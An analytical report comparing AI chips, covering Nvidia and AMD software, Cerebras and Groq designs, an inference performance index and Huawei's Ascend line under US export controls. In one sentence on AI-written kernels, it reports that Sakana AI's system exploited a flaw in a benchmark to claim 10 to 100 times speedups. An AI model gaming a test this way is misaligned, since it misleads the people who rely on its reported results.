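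These gaps can close quickly. AMD's chip matched the B200 on DeepSeek until 21 August, when improvements to vLLM put Nvidia ahead. Even with CUDA, Nvidia's software is not always ready for new models. Kimi K3 was too big for a single B200 server, and for a while vLLM could not split the model in the usual way while also using a standard technique for speeding up replies, so AMD was well ahead. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, the H100's generation, still ran the model poorly because nobody had tuned kernels for it.

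AI models that write kernels could make switching between chips much cheaper. In an early test, *KernelBench* (2025), Ouyang and colleagues gave language models 250 tasks on Nvidia GPUs, and the best models matched PyTorch's standard speed on fewer than a fifth. But Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important TPU kernel 23% faster on average, which shortened the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. In January 2026 the Anthropic engineer Tristan Hume wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 had matched the best human applicants on the company's hiring test, a two-hour exercise in speeding up code for a simulated chip. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results probably understate what they can do now.

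However, claims of large speedups need careful checking. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its system had written kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster, then admitted that the system had exploited a flaw in the test. It is also unclear which chipmakers gain most from automatic kernel writing. The technique helps Nvidia's engineers too, and models have been trained on far more code for CUDA than for Trainium or TPUs. The makers with the weakest software have the most to gain if models can learn to program their chips from the documentation.

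The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that AMD and other rivals were winning customers from Nvidia even before Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive in November 2026, and that his departure will probably help them. One of its examples is Cirrascale, a cloud provider with 25 data centres. Some of the biggest orders are weaker evidence about software than they seem. In February 2026, AMD offered Meta the same kind of share deal it had offered OpenAI, and having to offer a tenth of the company to win a customer shows that AMD is still at a heavy disadvantage as the second-placed supplier.

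Anthropic has shown that a leading developer can train and serve its models mostly on chips other than Nvidia's. But when it needed capacity quickly in 2026, it rented over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. Its agreements with SpaceX could grow to about the size of its minimum commitment to Google.

A company's ability to move away from Nvidia's chips probably depends on its size. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a 1% saving is worth about $224 million a year, enough to pay more than 400 engineers $500,000 each. A company that spends $10 million a year on compute would save $1 million if another chip were 10% cheaper to use, enough to pay two such engineers. It has to rely on PyTorch, vLLM and kernels that other people have published, most of which still work best on Nvidia's chips.

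## Cerebras and Groq chips, built to answer quickly

Cerebras and Groq are American start-ups whose chips generate text unusually fast for each user. Both designs address a bottleneck in how fast a chip can read a model's parameters from memory.

A single user of a 70-billion-parameter model on one H100 gets at most about 48 tokens per second, because the chip has to read every parameter for each token. This limit comes from memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic speed, so ten times the bandwidth would allow about 480 tokens per second, unless some other delay became the limit first.

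Most AI chips keep the model in HBM, but Cerebras and Groq chips keep it in SRAM, which is memory built into the processor's own silicon. SRAM is much faster because data travels a shorter distance over far more wires. It also takes up a lot of space because it usually needs six transistors for each bit, while HBM needs one transistor and a capacitor.

### Speed for one user or output for many

Serving many users at once puts a GPU's idle arithmetic units to work. But the chip also has to read a separate key-value cache, the data a model stores about the text so far, for each conversation. For Llama 3 70B with 16-bit numbers, Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens and 43 GB for one of 128,000.

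At an H100's bandwidth, reading 43 GB takes about 13 milliseconds, compared with 21 milliseconds for all of the model's parameters at 8 bits, so each additional long conversation noticeably slows responses for everyone. With short conversations, GPUs can serve large groups very efficiently, but each user gets only moderate speed.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes GPUs as less suited to very fast replies and puts the combined memory bandwidth of a server with eight Nvidia B200s at 64 TB/s. OpenAI and other laboratories are therefore evaluating Cerebras systems and Nvidia's Groq chips, which give up some total output for more speed per user. Voice assistants are an obvious use, because people notice even a short delay when a model such as OpenAI's GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time.

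### Cerebras keeps the wafer whole

Cerebras makes each chip from almost an entire silicon wafer, which chipmakers usually cut into dozens of dies. The chip is a square of about 46,000 square millimetres, more than 50 times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. The machine still prints one small area at a time, so the factory adds wires across the gaps where it would otherwise cut. Every wafer has some defects, so Cerebras includes spare cores and routes data around the faulty ones.

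Cerebras's current wafer, the WSE-3, has 4 trillion transistors, according to 虎嗅网's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), a Chinese-language article on inference chips. It has hundreds of thousands of small cores, each with its own memory, and a network connects neighbouring cores. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight AI platforms, lists a total of 44 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s, about 6,300 times the H100's. At six transistors per bit, 44 GB takes about 2.1 trillion transistors, so roughly half of the wafer's transistors must be memory.

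To run a model, the software assigns each layer to a region of the wafer and loads that layer's parameters into the memory there. The intermediate results for a token then move from region to region until the last layer produces the next token.

A 70-billion-parameter model needs two wafers if its parameters are stored at 8 bits, or four at 16 bits. The first wafer holds the first layers and passes its results to the next, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. In Llama 3 70B, those results are only 8,192 numbers per token, about 16 KB at 16 bits, so little data moves between wafers. Memory for conversations is a bigger problem. With 8-bit parameters, two wafers have 18 GB left. If the caches use 16 bits, that is enough for 13 conversations of 4,000 tokens, but not for one of 128,000.

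### Groq spreads the model over hundreds of chips

Groq makes chips of ordinary size, which it calls language processing units (LPUs). A first-generation LPU has only 0.23 GB of memory, all of it on the die, but reads it at 80 TB/s, which is more than the total memory bandwidth of the eight-GPU B200 server.

| | H100 | Cerebras CS-3 | Groq, first generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 44 | 0.23 |
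| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 21,000 | 80 |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 24 ms | 0.002 ms | 0.003 ms |
| Devices to hold 70 billion parameters at 8 bits | 1 | 2 | 305 |
| Devices to hold them at 16 bits | 2 | 4 | 609 |

The device counts come from dividing the memory a model needs by the memory on each device, which leaves no room for conversations. Golden and colleagues find that the platforms they compared need between 2 and 576 devices to run Llama 3.1 70B. Groq needs the most by far, and its 576 chips fill eight racks.

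Groq splits each layer's matrices across several chips and places successive layers on successive groups of chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly, which would normally involve requests, queues and waiting. Groq avoids most of this by having its compiler schedule in advance the clock cycle on which every number will move, both within a chip and between chips. The receiving chip can then start work on the planned cycle without checking that the data has arrived. This scheduling also lets the chips do without much of the control circuitry that other processors need.

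Because the schedule is fixed, engineers have to recompile the model when they change it. Golden and colleagues found that a build could take more than 75 minutes, and that the time grew in proportion to the number of chips.

Communication can also use up much of the time that fast memory saves. If a token passed through the chips one after another, reading 70 GB at 80 TB/s would take about 0.9 milliseconds. If eight chips shared each layer, reading would take 0.11 milliseconds, but the chips would also have to exchange results. Four one-microsecond exchanges in each of 80 layers would take 0.32 milliseconds, about three times as long as the reading. Groq's actual delays may be shorter, but faster memory would not reduce them.

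### What the xPU-athalon measured

Golden and colleagues at Harvard and Meta compared Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300X, Google's TPU v5e, Intel's first Gaudi chip, and the systems of Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. SambaNova, another American start-up, makes a chip with a grid of memory and arithmetic units that software can rearrange for each task.

They measured speed with Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to fit on one H100 or one Cerebras wafer. For larger models, they relied mostly on calculations because they had only one wafer and one rack of 72 Groq chips. The table gives the time per token with few simultaneous requests, and power as a share of each system's rated maximum.

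| | Time per token relative to H100 | Power while generating text | Power when idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100% | 50–60% | 20% |
| AMD MI300X | – | 80% | 20% |
| SambaNova | 49% | 75% | 40% |
| Groq | 30% | – | – |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 23% | 100% | 80% |

Cerebras was about 4.4 times as fast as the H100, and Groq about 3.3 times. These are large gains for someone waiting for an answer, but far smaller than the 6,300-fold difference in bandwidth between Cerebras and the H100. Once memory is no longer the bottleneck, other delays limit the speed, and an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't take very long to read from memory anyway.

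The comparison is a little uneven because the Groq and SambaNova speeds come from the companies' online services, where network delays and hidden software settings can affect the result. The H100 is also an old chip. Nvidia's Rubin has 5.7 times the H100's memory bandwidth, so the start-ups' lead over Nvidia's newest chips is probably smaller.

Golden and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to hardware. Groq's speed did not change significantly across 13 versions of its software over six months. But turning off the best software optimisations made the H100 up to 2.1 times slower, so software matters a good deal too. A factor of two is about half of Groq's lead on a logarithmic scale.

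#### Larger models and larger groups

For the 70-billion-parameter model, Golden and colleagues calculated the time and energy per token. They looked for platforms on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other platform was better on one measure without being worse on the other. With one user and a context of 128,000 tokens, Groq was on the frontier for generating text when communication between chips was assumed to take no time, but not with realistic delays.

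Cerebras did best with few simultaneous users, but as the number grew, SambaNova, AMD's MI300X, the H100 and Google's TPU offered better combinations of speed and energy use. With the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the H100 and MI300X were on the frontier of speed and energy use alongside Cerebras even with a single user. That model would take up at least ten Cerebras wafers at 8 bits, so Cerebras loses much of the advantage of keeping everything on one piece of silicon.

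*TEAS Bench* (2026), from Edinburgh's supercomputing centre EPCC, runs realistic agent tasks on Nvidia, AMD, Tenstorrent and Cerebras hardware. It reaches a similar conclusion, reporting that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same". The benchmark also counts the time an agent spends waiting for tools, such as a program it has started. If waiting takes up half of a task's time, making the model 4.4 times faster shortens the task by only 39%.

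#### Energy

A Cerebras system nominally uses 54% as much power as H100s with the same total peak speed, though this comparison is not very reliable because the peak figures mix number formats. Measurements are more useful, and show that Cerebras systems waste a lot of energy when they are lightly loaded.

The CS-3 draws 80% of its maximum power when idle. If it is busy a tenth of the time, its average power is 82% of the maximum, and each token takes about eight times as much energy as it would if the system were always busy. For an H100, the same usage raises the energy per token about fourfold. Golden and colleagues calculate that a Cerebras system has to be busy about 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. A popular online service could keep a system that busy, but a company that bought one for its own staff might not.

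Cerebras chips should use less energy to move data, since signals that stay on the wafer don't pass through a cable or a switch. Golden and colleagues report that sending data 161 mm takes over 34,000 times less energy per byte on the wafer than between H100s, and 2.7 times less than between Groq chips. However, their printed formula divides power by time, whereas energy is power multiplied by time, so the ratios are wrong unless the formula is only a misprint.

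#### Software

Groq's chip was the fastest at small individual operations. It multiplied matrices 14 times as fast as the H100 and calculated reciprocal square roots 300 times as fast. But it drew far more power than the other chips, and the physical hardware didn't support PyTorch's standard attention operation, which every modern language model needs in some form.

Getting a whole model to run was harder still. Putting a Llama model on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of coordination, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked. Cerebras was easier to use, with more than 30 ready-made models, but Golden and colleagues still could not simply raise the number of simultaneous requests. These problems matter less to customers who use the companies' online services, because the start-ups' engineers do the work.

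### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Accounts differ on whether Nvidia bought Groq. 虎嗅网 describes Groq as acquired, while Peake calls the deal a $20 billion "acquihire", in which the buyer mainly wants another company's people. Groq announced in December 2025 that it had given Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff moved to Nvidia. Nvidia did not formally buy Groq, which kept its cloud service and continued as a separate company under a new chief executive.

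In March 2026 Nvidia announced the first product, the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 new Groq chips with 128 GB of on-die memory in total, or 0.5 GB per chip. Each chip moves data at 150 TB/s. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the same figure for the Groq LPU. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits now needs 140 chips, so it fits in one rack instead of five.

Nvidia designed the Groq rack to work beside its Rubin GPUs. A Rubin rack has about 20,700 GB of HBM, 160 times as much memory as the Groq rack, so the GPUs have room for long conversations and many users. The Groq chips add the bandwidth to generate tokens quickly. Pairing the two addresses the main weakness of SRAM, its small capacity, since a single cache for 128,000 tokens would fill 187 first-generation Groq chips.

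Intel and SambaNova have proposed a similar division of labour, 虎嗅网 reports, with GPUs processing the prompt, SambaNova's chips generating the answer and ordinary processors running the tools. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues more generally for mixing chips because agents' tasks vary greatly in how much arithmetic they need for each byte of memory capacity or bandwidth. No single chip suits them all. Mixed systems are harder to keep fully used, though, because a shift in demand from long prompts to long answers leaves one kind of chip idle.

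### More experimental chips

Some designs go further, but few have reached large-scale use. The Canadian start-up Taalas wired the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B permanently into a chip, and in February 2026 it reported about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. Switching to a substantially different model requires a new chip. In-memory chips do arithmetic inside or right next to the memory. Patel and Singh consider them the most promising near-term solution to slow memory, used alongside GPUs. The start-up d-Matrix claims 30,000 tokens per second from one rack running Llama 3 70B, at 2 milliseconds per token, or 60 users at 500 tokens per second each. Light-based chips multiply numbers by combining beams of light, and brain-inspired chips save energy by calculating only when a signal arrives. Patel and Singh judge that neither is ready for production use with the largest models.

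### The Inference Performance Index

The H100-equivalent doesn't capture how quickly chips like these answer, because it compares chips only by their peak arithmetic speed. A first-generation Groq chip would count as a small fraction of an H100 however quickly it answered. Measures based on HBM don't capture this speed either, because Groq's chips have no HBM.

Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index on 9 November 2026. The index, which Li developed, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s does.

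Li found that, by this measure, the agentic inference capacity of the chips in Epoch AI's sales data grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Inference capacity per unit of 8-bit computing power therefore grew about 1.8-fold.

Better memory probably explains much of the difference. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites an Epoch AI chart showing that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown about 4.1-fold a year, although the periods may not match exactly.

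Communication between chips also matters. A B200 has about 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth, but in February 2026 SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* reported that a rack of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs performed up to 55 times as well as H100s. The newer GB300 rack performed up to 65 times as well as H100s when both used 8-bit numbers.

These are best cases at high speeds per user, where an H100 system can serve very few users. The fast links inside the rack let the GPUs split a large model, so each reads fewer parameters per token. Measuring each chip separately would miss this benefit.

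#### What the index leaves out

Software is the most important omission. An index of hardware properties gives a chip the same score whether its software is good or bad, although software largely determined whether AMD's MI355X could keep up with Nvidia's chips. Agents make software even more important because they repeatedly send the same long history to the model. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* explains that an operator has to send each request to the chips that already hold the relevant cache. Otherwise, the chips have to process the whole history again.

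A direct test includes these effects. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Nvidia says that in this test its GB300 rack serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 system. Nvidia chose which result to advertise, but the test does measure actual power and working software. However, someone has to run the test on every system, whereas Epoch AI can apply an index to chips that few outsiders can test.

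The best chip also depends on the job, which a single score can't show. In calculations by Golden and colleagues, Cerebras was ahead with few users and behind with many, so any ranking has to assume a typical number of users, model size and conversation length. Different assumptions could change the 4.6-fold figure considerably.

Epoch AI's sales data covers only the five largest chip designers, so the estimate of total capacity probably leaves out Cerebras and the chips that Groq sold itself. This should hardly affect the total so far because their volumes are small, but OpenAI's 750 MW order from Cerebras is large enough to make the omission more noticeable.

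Even 4.6-fold growth may not meet demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. In a shortage, operators have a reason to serve as many users as possible from each chip, which favours GPUs, and to reserve the fastest systems for customers who will pay extra for speed.

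## Huawei's Ascend chips under export controls

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs the Ascend series, the best-selling Chinese AI chips. US export rules cut it off from the best memory and from TSMC, which makes Nvidia's and Google's chips. Huawei now has to build its chips in older factories and link more chips together to make up for the lower performance of each one.

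Huawei's Ascend chips started out close behind Nvidia's. TSMC made the first data-centre chip in the series, the Ascend 910 of 2019, and TechInsights put its peak speed within 20% of the Nvidia A100's. The 910C of 2025 combined two chips of a later model, the 910B, in one package, which brought it to roughly 80% of an H100's performance, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025).

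The Ascend 950 followed in 2026 in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, which share a processor but have different memory. WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) reported that the 950DT would reach Huawei's cloud in August. In September, Huawei said that large systems built on the 950 were in commercial use. The table compares the 950 with Google's and Nvidia's chips. Its figures for the 950 come from Huawei's white paper, as listed in Lockwood's online reference on the Ascend line.

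| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Google Ironwood | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit peak (trillion/s) | about 750 | 486 | 547 | 2,307 | 4,000 |
| Dense 8-bit floating-point peak (trillion/s) | none | 919 | 1,034 | 4,600 | 17,500 |
| Dense 4-bit peak (trillion/s) | none | 1,784 | 2,007 | none | 35,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 128 | 144 | 192 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 19.2 |

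At 16 bits, the 950DT is about a quarter slower than the 910C, the chip it replaces, mainly because Huawei reduced the processor silicon in each package from about 1,330 to 800 square millimetres. Speed per square millimetre rose by about a fifth. The 950DT's headline speed is higher only because it can use 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C can't.

The Ascend chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth. With the same 70-billion-parameter model, bandwidth would limit a single user to about 57 tokens per second on a 950DT and 23 on a 950PR, compared with 48 on an H100.

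The best published power figure is for the Atlas 350, a card with a cut-down 950PR that draws just under 600 W. It performs about 1.3 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, compared with 2.8 trillion for the H100 and 7.6 trillion for Rubin at its reported 2,300 W.

Rubin's 4-bit speed is 17.5 times that of the 950DT. Huawei plans to release the 960DT, with twice the 950's speed, in early 2027. This should narrow the gap for a while, though Rubin would still be almost nine times as fast. 李 (2026) reports from Huawei's annual conference, in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, that the release is three quarters earlier than originally planned.

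### Older lithography and working dies

The most advanced factories print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines with 193-nanometre light. To print lines too fine for a single exposure at that wavelength, SMIC splits a layer's pattern over several masks and exposes them one after another. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres.

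Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Rubin. It expects TSMC to keep this roughly twofold lead until 2030. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%, so most of the fourfold gain Huawei has promised between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, planned for 2028, has to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

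Larger dies are expensive when a process has many defects. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

share that works = *e*^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the die's area and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processor. If 70% of those work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies intact. By the same formula, about 18% of dies would work at 665 square millimetres, the size of the 910C's, and 35% at 400, the size of the 950's. A wafer would then yield twice as much usable silicon, which probably explains why Huawei accepted a smaller chip.

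The 70% is only an assumption, and the formula undercounts usable dies, because a die with a few broken cores can still be sold. Huawei lists the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 cores, presumably for this reason.

Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC despite export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei obtained about 3 million of them through a Chinese proxy company, enough for computing power equal to about a million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will add less computing power than that in all of 2026.

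Huawei's long-term plan is to stack two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are easier to stack because they are small and run cool. Huawei reports that the 2026 model fits 54% more transistors into the same area. Under the assumptions above, about half of two-layer phone chips would have two good dies, but only 1% to 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked design.

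### The memory shortage

HBM supply currently limits Huawei more than processor die supply does. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck in September 2025. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on them took effect, and each 910C needs eight. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to make HBM in volume.

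This shortage is probably why the 950 comes in two versions. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for processing prompts, where arithmetic is usually the limit. The 950DT gets the scarce fast memory and is meant for training and generating tokens. Huawei calls both kinds of memory HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's is closer to the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

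Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by adding up the memory it can get.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Huawei's total of 1.5 million chips is about a quarter of Nvidia's expected 5.9 million. Because each Ascend chip is much slower, Huawei's total is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI treats unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors as illegal sales, converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the results speculative. But they account for a small share of the total, which also matches the shipments Huawei was reportedly planning.

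Chinese memory production should grow quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of this memory to grow from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's. Without foreign or slower memory, Huawei's output of computing power would therefore stay near 1% of Nvidia's.

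### Linking chips with light

Huawei responds by connecting far more chips than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, and Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes 16 racks joined by 6,912 optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia uses copper cables inside its racks because they are cheap and reliable, but Huawei's Eric Xu said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025) that copper can connect at most two cabinets at the speeds these systems need. Optical links reach much further but fail more often. Xu said Huawei had made them 100 times more reliable, partly by switching to another path within about 100 nanoseconds of a fault.

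Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of these systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The table compares one with Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Dense 16-bit peak, whole system (quadrillion/s) | 289 | 288 |
| Dense 16-bit peak, per chip (trillion/s) | about 750 | 4,000 |
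| Total memory (TB) | 49 | 21 |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 1,380 |
| Power (kW) | about 580 | about 180 |
| 16-bit peak per kW (trillion/s) | about 500 | 1,600 |

The two systems have the same 16-bit speed, but Huawei's needs more than five times as many chips and about three times as much power. The Nvidia rack is over four times as fast as Huawei's system with 8-bit numbers, because Rubin runs faster at that precision and the 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode.

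Both power figures are estimates. The Huawei figure assumes 1.5 kW per chip, calculated from Epoch AI's numbers for the Horinger data centre, and includes networking and host processors but not cooling. The Nvidia figure is based on the company's claim that 100 MW can power 40,000 Rubin GPUs, including cooling, so the comparison slightly favours Huawei.

Huawei itself compared its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with Nvidia's Rubin rack. The SuperPoD links up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, and Xu said it would have 56.8 times as many processors as the Rubin rack and 6.7 times the computing power. He counted Nvidia's dies, as Nvidia did at the time. If packages are counted instead, Huawei uses 114 times as many chips. The machine Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！* (董, 2026).

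These chips can't all communicate as freely as the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's rack, which can all send at full speed at the same time. Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and messages between distant chips share links that may be congested. The advertised 2 TB/s is the total each chip can send and receive, so it doesn't measure the speed between two distant chips. Software therefore has to keep most traffic between nearby chips. Models that divide their work among many small experts may suit this design, because most messages between experts are tiny.

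Huawei says its links raise utilisation in a cluster of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35%. It also says communication takes up more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). If faster links are the only change, communication must have taken at least 43% of the time and almost completely disappeared for utilisation to rise from 20% to 35%. Huawei also cites a simulation in which utilisation rose 2.75-fold, which would require communication to have taken at least 64% of the time. Faster links probably help a good deal, but independent measurements on real training runs would be much better evidence.

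The optics also use a lot of power. For the Ascend 960, Huawei has moved the conversion between electricity and light close to the processor, where 5,500 optical units replace 48,000 separate modules. 董 reports that this saves more than 550 kW, or about 130 W for each of the system's 4,096 chips.

### The Horinger data centre

One of Huawei's largest AI data centres is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimate that it has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

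The estimate started with satellite photographs of the campus's cooling equipment. The size and number of the cooling units show roughly how much computing equipment a building can hold. The estimate excluded one of the campus's three zones because it had few cooling towers. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to identify which buildings were running, based on water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured ghost images of the fans, which appear when a fan turns while the satellite is taking the picture. Three of the four buildings showed signs of activity. The study also applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for racks in the area, which leaves 170 MW in use.

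Photographs can't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye estimated the mix from Huawei's sales over time, assuming that it installs chips about four months after they are sold. Their estimate was about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B. The 910C figure would be about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026, which is plausible for a flagship site.

The 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is right. Even the top of the range is far below Colossus 2, so the main finding doesn't depend much on the exact estimate. The study covers only one site, but a broad search found only two others in China that were likely to match or slightly exceed it.

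Horinger has less computing power than Colossus 2 only partly because it uses less electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at about 946 MW, so Horinger uses 18% as much power for 7% as much computing. Each H100-equivalent takes about 2.1 kW at Horinger and 0.8 kW at Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when another building opens with Ascend 950 chips.

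### Other designers and the models on Chinese chips

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also making more of their own AI chips and compete with Huawei for the same Chinese memory. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that export controls have encouraged Chinese designers to move from GPUs to custom chips, which can be cheaper to make with the processes available in China. The controls have thus increased the variety of designs while slowing improvements in single-chip speed.

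The Chinese government has pushed companies to buy Ascend chips. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a GPU Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The government later barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres.

Serving finished models on Chinese chips has gone better than training new ones. Huawei's cloud served DeepSeek's models on the 910B and 910C in early 2025. But Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei itself has trained language models on Ascend, including the 135-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra.

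The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. Arithmetic speed wouldn't rule it out. If the model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token and learns from 30 trillion tokens, training takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. At 20% utilisation, 50,000 accelerators as fast as the 910C could do this in about two weeks. Keeping that many chips running together without constant failures is harder.

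Software is a large part of that difficulty. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, has just over 5,000 monthly active developers, 李 reports. The 950 should be easier to program because its hardware supports the many-threads style that CUDA programs use, although this support takes up space on an already smaller die.

DeepSeek seems willing to try again. It plans to install at least 160,000 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and would provide about as much computing power as Horinger has now. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has opened a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips. It is probably far from full, since filling it would take about 670,000 of Huawei's 910C chips at 1.5 kW each, and Tom's Hardware puts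 Huawei's shipments for all of 2025 at about 812,000.

### Whether the controls helped Huawei

The best evidence that the controls hold China back is how far Huawei has fallen behind Nvidia since 2019. Huawei still had access to TSMC then, and made a chip nearly as fast as Nvidia's. It has since lost that access, and its newest chip has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects Huawei's output of computing power to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even though Huawei is making more chips every year.

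Some of the evidence for the opposite view is weaker than it looks. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the restrictions, and notes that Nvidia sold none of its H20 chips in China in one quarter of 2025. The H20 was a slower GPU that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. But the US government had begun requiring an export licence for it that April, so the lack of sales is weak evidence of what Chinese customers wanted.

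Huawei's prices suggest that it has a protected market. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, while Nvidia's H100, with nearly twice the 8-bit speed and slightly less memory bandwidth, costs about $25,000. Huawei would struggle to sell many 950DTs at that price if its customers could freely buy Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. As Peddie (2026) points out in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. It has delayed a full expansion abroad to serve customers at home. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

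Both views can be right, because the controls cover different things. Restrictions on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while restrictions on lithography machines and memory limit how many it can supply. Selling China more Nvidia chips would take away some of Huawei's customers but give Chinese developers far more computing power. CFR estimates that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

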